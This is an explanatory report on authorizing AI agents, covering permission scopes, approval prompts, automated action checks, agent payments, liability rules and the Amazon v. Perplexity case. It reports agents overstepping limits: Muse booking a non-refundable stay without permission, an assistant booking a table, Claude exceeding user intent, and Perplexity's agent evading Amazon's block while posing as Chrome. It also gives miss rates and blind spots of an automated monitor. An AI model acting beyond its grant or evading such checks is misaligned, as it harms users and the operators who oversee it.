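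A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their programming interfaces. To read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can use either a scope (a named permission) that allows 286 methods across 10 services, including some that change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 methods across 27 services. Neither scope contains the other, so the safer choice depends on whether the user worries more about damage or about exposure.

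Xu found this problem in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's services and 30–33% of those built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365. The tasks were groups of related operations taken from the companies' own tables, so the rate for real errands could differ. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That would help an administrator setting up a connector for a whole company, but it would give an ordinary user one more technical decision.

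Some systems choose scopes by comparing their meaning with that of the task. According to Zhou and Zhang, El Helou and colleagues issue tokens this way. This could spare users from learning Google's list of scopes, but a request to "sort out my calendar" is close in meaning to both moving events and deleting them. Surapani and colleagues similarly warn that a manipulated prompt could produce limits that are too wide in PAuth, which derives them from parts of the user's written request. They recommend judging all such systems by how many attacks they stop, how often they block legitimate actions, and how much work they create for users.

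### What agents ask about by default

However carefully software derives a grant, some actions still call for an explicit yes. The makers of consumer agents have settled on different defaults.

Meta says Muse shows the user exactly what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something, then waits for approval. Every purchase needs a new approval. For other tasks, users can let Muse continue without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. They can also let it read email but not send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* explains that Muse's gateway, the Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. This is how Meta describes the design, but one employee's Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission.

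As of December 2025, ChatGPT's connectors asked less often. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude both requested a fixed set of permissions when a user connected a service such as Gmail, then acted without asking for confirmation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asked only about actions it classed as high-risk, such as using the network. ChatGPT's newer cloud browser also asks before using a new site or making a payment.

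Anthropic has been replacing many of its approval requests with auto mode, which automatically checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for its coding agent on most individual and team plans from August 14. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

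### What makes a yes meaningful

Vuppala's article in Biometric Update follows an imaginary employee, Emily, who asks an agent for access to a dashboard. The agent has to turn this into a specific request, and if two dashboards match, it asks which one she means. It then shows her exactly what it will submit. Her confirmation covers one request, for one account to view one dashboard, and it expires if the agent doesn't use it.

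The system that receives the request compares it with what Emily confirmed and accepts it only once. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Emily must confirm again before the agent can ask for a different dashboard or more access. When somebody later approves the request, the system checks that Emily is still eligible.

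Approval also has to come from the user, not from an agent clicking the approve button. For riskier actions, Vuppala would require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, which proves that the user's own device was used.

For the flight, the user would approve one exact ticket and price, and the approval might lapse after 15 minutes. If the fare rose from $360 to $390 before the agent paid, the agent would have to ask again, even though the new fare was still under $400. A user who finds this tiresome could approve "this flight, up to $400" instead. But the airline couldn't tell from a general "yes, go ahead" at the start of the conversation which ticket the user had accepted.

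All of this makes it clear what the user approved. It doesn't ensure that the user read it.

### How carefully do people read requests?

Phones had similar problems long before AI agents. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) recounts an early study in which Felt and colleagues compared the permissions that about 940 Android apps requested with those their code needed. About a third of the apps requested permissions they didn't need.

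Android apps originally asked for all their permissions at installation, but phones now mostly ask when an app needs one, such as access to the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that this works because a phone app needs only a handful of permissions. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single task, so the same approach would constantly interrupt the user.

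Users still get many requests when permissions are grouped. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found that between 18% and 60% of tasks needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A simulated user who judged each request individually had to confirm about a quarter as many requests as when every method needed its own approval. No real people took part, so the simulation couldn't measure whether anyone would keep reading the requests.

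Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users weren't paying attention. But many users had also switched off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them off.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

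Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), regardless of session length. The comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage somewhat, because the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that auto mode was safe. Even so, users would have to be much more careful than the testers to match it.

Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

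Auto mode also makes mistakes. It checks actions with a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. In an earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

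In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. An outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found a miss rate of 81%, partly because some risky file edits skip the check. Anthropic advises people to personally review important changes to live systems.

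People seem to engage more with requests to approve a whole plan than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may just have more opinions about plans than about commands. Still, the figures suggest that an agent booking a flight should ask about the route, dates and budget together, then ask once more before paying, but not before every search.

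### When is a question worth the interruption?

A question is useful only if the action might be unwanted, the user would notice, and the mistake would cost something. This gives a simple rule. The agent should ask when:

**p × a × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the action is unwanted, a is the chance that the user notices this when asked, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the loss from interrupting the user.

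Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has picked the wrong $400 flight, the user would catch the mistake 90% of the time if asked, and an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.90 × $400 = $3.60, so it is worth the interruption. If the user pays less attention and would catch the mistake only 10% of the time, asking prevents an average loss of 40 cents and is not worth the interruption.

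The question breaks even at an attention rate of 12.5%. It would barely have been worth asking at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, and at the 5% rate seen late in a session it would have saved only 20 cents. People may pay more attention to a payment from their own card than to a command in a practice project, but that doesn't justify assuming a 90% rate without measuring it.

The rule gives different answers for different actions. All the figures in this table are invented.

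| Action | Chance unwanted | Chance the user notices | Loss | Value of asking | Ask at a cost of $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the flight to the calendar | 2% | 90% | $1 | $0.02 | No |
| Send the itinerary to the colleague | 1% | 90% | $20 | $0.18 | No |
| Buy the ticket | 1% | 90% | $400 | $3.60 | Yes |
| Buy the ticket after dozens of other requests | 1% | 10% | $400 | $0.40 | No |
| Email a tax return to a new address | 5% | 50% | $2,000 | $50.00 | Yes |

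The value of asking also depends on what else the agent has asked. Five unnecessary questions cost $2.50 in interruptions. If they reduce the user's attention to the payment from 90% to 80%, they also add 40 cents to the expected loss from that payment. Meta's executives made the same point to Axios when explaining why Muse doesn't ask about every small action.

The risk remains even when asking would cost more than it saves. A 1% chance of losing $400 is an expected loss of $4. With attention at 10%, asking reduces that loss to $3.60 but adds a 50-cent interruption, for a total of $4.10. Both asking and carrying on are poor options, so the agent's maker should look for another.

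Blocking the action removes the whole $4 but also the action's value. That makes sense for an optional seat upgrade worth $2 to the user, but not for the flight itself.

Delaying an action gives the user a better chance to notice it before it takes effect. An email can wait ten minutes in the outbox with a cancel button, and an agent can hold a fare until the evening, when the user has time to review it. A delay is less useful if nobody looks before it ends, or if the fare is about to go up.

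Making an action reversible reduces the loss from a mistake. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day and the user is likely to check the receipt, a wrong booking might cause only $20 worth of trouble. The expected loss is then 20 cents, too little to justify asking even an attentive user. An agent that moves emails to a folder where the user can recover them needs fewer approvals than one that deletes them permanently. An agent can't take back a tax return it has emailed to a stranger, so it should ask first or refuse to send it.

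An automatic check can also help when the user's attention is low. If one caught 89% of unwanted purchases, as auto mode did with dangerous commands, it would prevent $3.56 of the $4 expected loss without interrupting the user. Purchases are probably harder to judge, because a check can detect a command that wipes a database but may have no information showing that the user meant the following Friday.

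### Can software predict the user's answer?

In a study published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether software could learn a person's choices about sharing data and make some of them automatically. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

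Participants often shared data that the task didn't need, and nine in ten did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. When they wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive information. They withheld a child's name 65% of the time, and they chose "always share" less often for finance (22%) than for entertainment (56%).

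The researchers then built a model to predict each person's decisions. They gave a language model the person's earlier answers, details such as age and attitude to privacy, and suggestions based on people who had made similar choices. The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always chose to share would have been right about 69% of the time. With no history of a user's decisions, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had the user's answers from one to four earlier tasks, so a new user would need to answer some questions before the predictions became useful.

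The model can also decide only the requests it is confident about and leave the rest to the user. At a stricter threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong and leave 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, the user would not have to answer any questions, but the model would make about 149 errors.

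Whether those errors matter depends on the loss they cause. At the stricter threshold, about one prediction in 18 is wrong. If asking the user costs 50 cents and always gets the right answer, predicting is worthwhile only when the average mistake costs less than about $9. Without the threshold, that limit falls to about $3.40. A mistake about a user's taste in films probably costs less than either limit, while a mistake about a passport scan costs more than both.

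The model's accuracy also varied widely between people. It was right every time for 12.7% of users, but averaged only 69.7% accuracy for the fifth of users with the worst results. It was least accurate for people who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. Those users may have the most carefully considered preferences, so a confident prediction could serve them badly.

A bigger problem is that the researchers trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose one of those for fewer than half of the data requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The 85.1% therefore measures how well the model predicts decisions that people were willing to automate. For the other requests, the most accurate prediction would be that the user wants to be asked.

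Asking for a user's consent and predicting it with a model fail in different ways. A tired user may approve a dangerous command without reading it, while a model can apply the same standard all day. But a model trained on the choices of people who over-share will over-share too. It also lacks any information the user hasn't given it. If the user decided that morning to cancel a trip, the model may still approve the booking, whereas a permission request would give even an inattentive user a chance to stop it.

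Predictions are therefore best suited to low-stakes, reversible decisions and to refusals, since an agent that wrongly withholds a piece of data can usually ask for it later. Janus, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, first applies the user's standing rules. A permission assistant then handles the calls that those rules don't approve, and it can consult the user. Such an assistant could reasonably predict that a user will share a seat preference with an airline, but it shouldn't use a prediction to widen the agent's grant or approve a payment. The agent's records should also distinguish predictions from the user's actual approvals.

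## How is an agent's spending limited, and who pays for a wrong purchase?

A payment is easier to limit than most things an agent does, because it has an amount, a payee and a date. Software can compare all three with fixed values, and the card issuer, the bank behind the card, already checks each payment before approving it. For the flight errand, the check could be:

**approve only if amount ≤ $400, payee = the airline, and today ≤ the expiry date**

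Unlike a request to tidy an inbox, a purchase has an amount that the card issuer can check. But when an agent books a flight, the issuer often receives little more than the airline's name and the total, so it could approve a $380 ticket for the wrong Friday.

The limit also applies only to the card it is set on. In the flight example, the airline account already stores another card, which an agent with the login could charge instead. To prevent this, the user would have to remove that card first, and the agent could still spend any air miles in the account.

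### One-time cards, payment tokens and mandates

Meta's Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe. The user connects a Link account, Muse proposes a purchase, and the user approves the amount in the chat. According to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), more than a million shops accept Link directly, where the payment can use the user's saved method. At other shops, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card number that is valid only for the approved purchase. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* instead describes a one-time card for every transaction. In both accounts, Muse doesn't receive the user's real card number, and a thief who copies a used one-time number can't spend anything with it.

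In October, Link users still had to approve each purchase, though Stripe planned to let them set a budget instead. The card's limit is therefore whatever amount the user approves, even if it exceeds the budget in the original request. Stripe reported that agents' purchases through Link had grown 38-fold in a month but didn't publish the number.

Card networks offer payment tokens, which are substitute card numbers, not the access tokens described earlier. The network keeps a record of the real card behind each token. It can tie a token to one agent and cancel it without replacing the user's card. *The next generation of commerce*, by American Express, sets out a plan to issue such tokens only to verified agents and to let cardholders manage spending limits in the American Express app. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits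 that match it and keep records, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company introduced in September 2025, adds signed records called mandates. The user signs the terms of a purchase on their own device and, as with Proof's signed approvals, any later change to the terms invalidates the signature. The protocol's first version has three kinds of mandate:

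- A cart mandate covers one exact purchase. The shop signs the items and the price, and the user signs them too.
- An intent mandate covers a purchase that the user won't be there to approve, such as a fare that drops overnight. The user signs the conditions in advance, including any price limit and expiry time.
- A payment mandate lets the card network and issuer see that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

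Mandates don't move any money, so the agent still needs a card or another way to pay.

### A $380 ticket from request to settlement

Suppose the airline, the wallet and the card network all support these instruments.

1. The user asks for a flight under $400 on Friday, December 11. The agent's maker stores the request.
2. The agent picks a $380 ticket. The airline returns the flight, the passenger's name and the total, and signs them.
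3. The user's phone displays those terms on a screen the agent doesn't control. The user approves, and the phone signs the cart mandate.
4. The wallet supplies a one-time card or payment token that works for $380 at that airline.
5. The airline checks the signatures and sends the charge to its own bank, which passes it through the card network to the issuer.
6. The issuer checks the token, the amount and the available credit, then approves the charge. The airline issues the ticket, although so far the issuer has only reserved the $380.
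7. Settlement usually follows within a few days. The issuer pays the airline's bank through the network, minus fees, and the user owes the issuer $380.

If the connection fails at step 5 and the agent tries to pay twice, the second charge is declined because the card works only once. If the fare rises to $430 after the user has signed, the new total doesn't match the mandate and the agent has to ask the user again.

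| Party | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| User | The flight and total on the approval screen | Whether the agent overlooked a better fare |
| Agent's maker | The request, the agent's steps and the approval | What the user meant but didn't write |
| Airline | That the user's key signed this exact booking | What the user originally asked for |
| Card network | That the token is valid and belongs to a registered agent | Whether the flight suits the user |
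| Card issuer | The account, payee, amount and token | Whether the agent followed the request |

### What does a signed record prove?

If the agent had picked December 18 and the user had approved it without noticing the mistake, every check would still pass. The signature proves that the user's key was used to approve a ticket for the 18th, but not that the user read the date or that the agent understood the request.

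The record is more useful when the ticket differs from the signed terms. If the user signed for the 11th and the agent bought a ticket for the 18th, anyone can see the error without interpreting the conversation.

An intent mandate leaves more room for dispute because the agent chooses the ticket after the user has signed. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could object that the ticket obviously had to be usable. The signed terms can't settle that dispute because they didn't specify a connection time.

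Without mandates, even a clear violation can be hard to prove. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's maker has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access token the user approved weeks earlier, which still allowed purchases.

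The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting under a user's authority to keep real-time records of what they do. It wouldn't expressly require records that connect the agent's maker, the shop and the payment service.

### US rules for debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, it defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who started it the "access device", meaning a card, PIN or other means of making transfers, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers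 are no longer authorised.

The CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exception even when a relative or colleague spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer has to cover the whole loss from any spending before the bank receives notice. If the same rule applies to AI agents, a user who shares a bank login with an agent and asks for a ticket under $400 must pay if the agent buys one for $900.

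Objecting that software isn't a "person" probably wouldn't help the user. Regulation E's definition of a person includes companies, so a bank could argue that the user gave the login to the agent's maker. If a court instead treated the agent as the user's tool, the user would be the one who started the transfer. A ticket in the user's name may also count as a benefit.

Turning off access in the agent's settings doesn't notify the bank. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that consumers can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and that a written notice takes effect when they mail it. Someone who has shared a password should also change it, because notifying the bank doesn't remove the password from the agent.

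However, if a hacker steals a consumer's login from a company the consumer shared it with and uses it to make a transfer, the CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorised. The consumer's carelessness doesn't increase their liability, and no contract can waive these rights.

Prompt injection falls between those cases, and the rule doesn't clearly favour the bank or the user. The attacker commits fraud without obtaining the login, by tricking the agent that already has it into making the transfer. The bank could cite the exception for shared access devices, but the user could reply that they never gave the attacker anything.

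### US rules for credit cards

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z, treats a credit card purchase as unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law usually determines whether the person had authority, and the issuer has to prove that they did. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if a thief orders online with only the details printed on the card.

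In most cases, the cardholder still pays for an agent's mistake. Under the official comment, a cardholder who gives someone their card is liable when that person exceeds the authority they were given, until the issuer receives notice. But Goodwin notes that consumers who pay by credit card can dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. That could help with a shirt the user refuses to accept, but it is less likely to help with a plane ticket if the airline provided the flight the agent booked.

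| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded the user's price limit | The user probably pays | The user probably pays, unless a dispute with the seller succeeds |
| The agent paid again after the user notified the bank or issuer | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| A thief stole the details from the agent's maker | Unauthorised | Unauthorised; the user owes $50 at most |
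| A malicious page made the agent pay | Unsettled | Unsettled; depends on authority under state law |

US regulators don't appear to have applied either rule to an AI agent. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that regulators have privately told banks the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. The table therefore applies rules for people to software, and a court could disagree with it.

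### The UK and the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But the payer bears the whole loss if they broke their duty to keep login details safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence. A bank would probably argue that typing a password into an agent breaks that duty.

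For most online payments, European banks must also tie the customer's approval code to a specific amount and payee. A code for $380 to the airline won't work for $900 or for another shop. The laws also let licensed companies start payments from a customer's account. If one of them causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company.

In Britain, the credit card company also shares the seller's liability for a breach of contract on most purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. Like the American right to dispute a purchase, this does little to help a user whose agent ordered the wrong thing from an honest shop.

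### What the banks and American Express promise

In October 2026, Bank of America asked customers not to share their usernames and passwords with anyone, including AI agents (TechRadar, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). The bank said that customers who share them anyway are "responsible for activity resulting from that access" (quoted in National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #514*).

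This is close to what Regulation E already provides for an agent's own mistakes, but it is too broad if "activity" includes theft by a hacker who broke into the agent maker's systems. Citi's new terms are also too broad, because they leave customers at fault even if the agent gets hacked, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. A bank's terms can't remove a protection that federal law gives the customer.

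Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, also require customers to keep proof that they withdrew an agent's authority and to show it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent received the order to stop but kept going. Under Regulation E, the customer's notice to the bank should decide the matter.

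American Express has taken the opposite approach. On April 14, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents. The published terms set these conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent's maker has registered the agent and connected it to the American Express developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
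- The purchase differs from that intent.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where the shop allows it.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the mistake caused. American Express may reject a claim when the intent is subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel. A claim should succeed if the user signed for December 11 and the agent bought December 18, but fail if the user signed for the 18th by mistake. A claim over Goodwin's one-hour connection would probably fail too, because the ticket matched the stated conditions.

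These terms are provisional. In May, American Express still described the protection as a future offering and had not yet published the list of registered agents. Kiplinger wrote in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

Link's protection for Muse purchases includes coverage for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns of eligible purchases. The return guarantee could help someone whose agent bought the wrong shirt, but it doesn't cover every purchase that results from a misunderstanding.

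### Who should bear the loss?

One argument for making the user pay for a wrong purchase is that the user chose the agent, wrote the request and benefits from the errand. It also encourages people to read the total before approving. This is reasonable when the phone has just displayed one price and one date, but less reasonable after dozens of approvals, when people tend to read less carefully. Users also can't inspect the model or fix its errors. Kiplinger passes on advice to give the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, which at least caps the loss.

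The agent's maker can fix those errors, and it usually has the fullest record of what the user asked for. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked the assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Only the maker could have easily prevented that mistake. Vogel notes that California no longer lets companies escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The user still needs a legal claim, such as breach of contract. Goodwin expects US courts to decide such disputes case by case.

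Makers may also be able to afford to refund wrong purchases. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). As a made-up example, suppose the fee were 2%, or $7.60 on a $380 ticket. If one ticket in 1,000 were wrong and worthless, refunds would cost the maker an average of 38 cents a ticket. The fee would cover refunds as long as no more than one ticket in 50 was wrong. However, users would claim more often once refunds were available, and a maker facing those claims might ban purchases, as Anthropic does for Claude in Chrome. Someone running OpenClaw on their own computer may have no company to claim from.

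The case for making the shop pay is that it earns money from the sale, can often take the goods back at little cost, and can show its refund terms before the agent pays. But a shop that delivered what the agent ordered has done nothing wrong. Goodwin warns that shops may end up paying anyway, because customers who dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to claim that the delivery failed. Large shops can pass this risk to the agent's maker by contract, but small ones usually can't. Target has instead changed its customer agreement to treat agents' purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

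A bank can spread losses across millions of customers and block a suspicious payment before it goes out. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, warned in January that banks might bear the risk of agents' errors, partly because Regulation E requires them to fix "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. That argument is weaker when the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested. A bank that knows only the login can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed their mind.

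With a signed mandate, the bank could make that distinction. The user could then bear the loss when the agent followed terms they clearly approved, and the agent's maker could bear it when the agent departed from them. The bank could refund the user first and then recover the money from the maker, as European banks do with licensed payment companies. A user whose agent bought a $380 ticket for the wrong day would not have to sue Meta or OpenAI to get the money back.

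## May a website refuse an agent that its customer has sent?

Carefully limited permissions are useless if the website refuses the agent. Delta is stopping AI agents from booking tickets, according to a report in The Verge cited by Search Engine Journal, so the flight errand would fail there whatever the user had authorised.

An agent needs permission from both the user whose account it enters and the company that runs the website. A US court ruled in 2016 that a company could refuse access even when its users had allowed it. Ten years later, the same court declined to apply that ruling to an AI agent in a browser.

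### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008, it offered rewards to users who invited their friends. When users clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!", Power caused Facebook to send the invitations. According to Midpage's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures* (2016), more than 60,000 emails went out. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Power admitted that it got around the blocks and went on copying data.

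Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Power argued that its users had agreed to everything it did.

That defence worked only for the period before the letter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016) that a company breaks the law if it carries on after the website has explicitly withdrawn permission, and that technical tricks don't excuse it. Vachani was Power's chief executive. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

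The judges compared Power to someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box. The friend has agreed, but the borrower arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank refuses entry. The borrower then needs permission from both the friend and the bank, as the legal commentary *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) recounts.

A bank has an obvious reason to turn away someone carrying a shotgun. The Cato Institute (2017), a libertarian think tank that supported Power, argued that Facebook had no such reason to refuse Power. It said that users owned their data and that Facebook refused Power because Power was a competitor. But the court's rule depended on whether Facebook had withdrawn permission, not on why it had done so.

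### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon relied on that rule when it tried to remove Perplexity's agent from its store. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) says that in November 2024, before the Comet browser existed, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and according to the letter, Perplexity released within 24 hours a version that evaded the block. The two companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

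Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of the store and destroy the data they had collected. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

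The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. When its agent shops on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, according to a brief by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others. The judges quoted the brief as the clearest description of the system.

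Perplexity therefore argued that it had never entered Amazon's computers. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't choose what to click. Perplexity's servers direct the agent, so Amazon considered the agent's actions to be Perplexity's, just as the invitations had been Power's.

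On August 4, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three judges that the CFAA covers access by a person and that the agent is a tool, so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and returning instructions doesn't by itself count as entering Amazon's computers.

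*Power Ventures* didn't settle the question, because its judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and discussed only whether it had permission. Smith also warned that, under Amazon's reading, customers who switched on the agent might be guilty of helping Perplexity break a criminal law. Courts are supposed to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused.

This was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may enter websites for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Smith limited the decision to access under the two hacking laws, on the facts then before the court, so it didn't create a general right to send an agent. Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. The opinion leaves open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control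 the agent so closely that Perplexity itself accesses the site.

That last point could matter a great deal for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and Muse, which both contact websites from computers that the agent's maker provides. A court could more easily find that the maker had accessed the site, and the two-permission rule from *Power Ventures* might then apply in full. An agent in the user's own browser is currently in a stronger legal position, although services usually find such an agent harder to identify.

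### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach in an amended complaint of September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Perplexity asked Judge Chesney's court to dismiss the complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

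In the latest ruling, the judge narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, December 1, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

### How companies responded in autumn 2026

Most companies don't need a court order to refuse an agent, because they can block any they recognise. Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon thus treated the visit as a breach of contract by the customer.

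Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Both statements can be true, because Meta could store credentials without showing them to the model.

Banks have been at least as strict. Help Net Security reports that in October JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents, including Muse and Instinct, from directly accessing customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank wouldn't let in "just any agent", so it may still admit agents it approves.

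| Company | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse; has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from directly accessing customer accounts |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them from accounts |
| Delta | Stops them from booking tickets |
| Home Depot | Will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer |
| Walmart | Gives each agent a separate profile in the customer's account |

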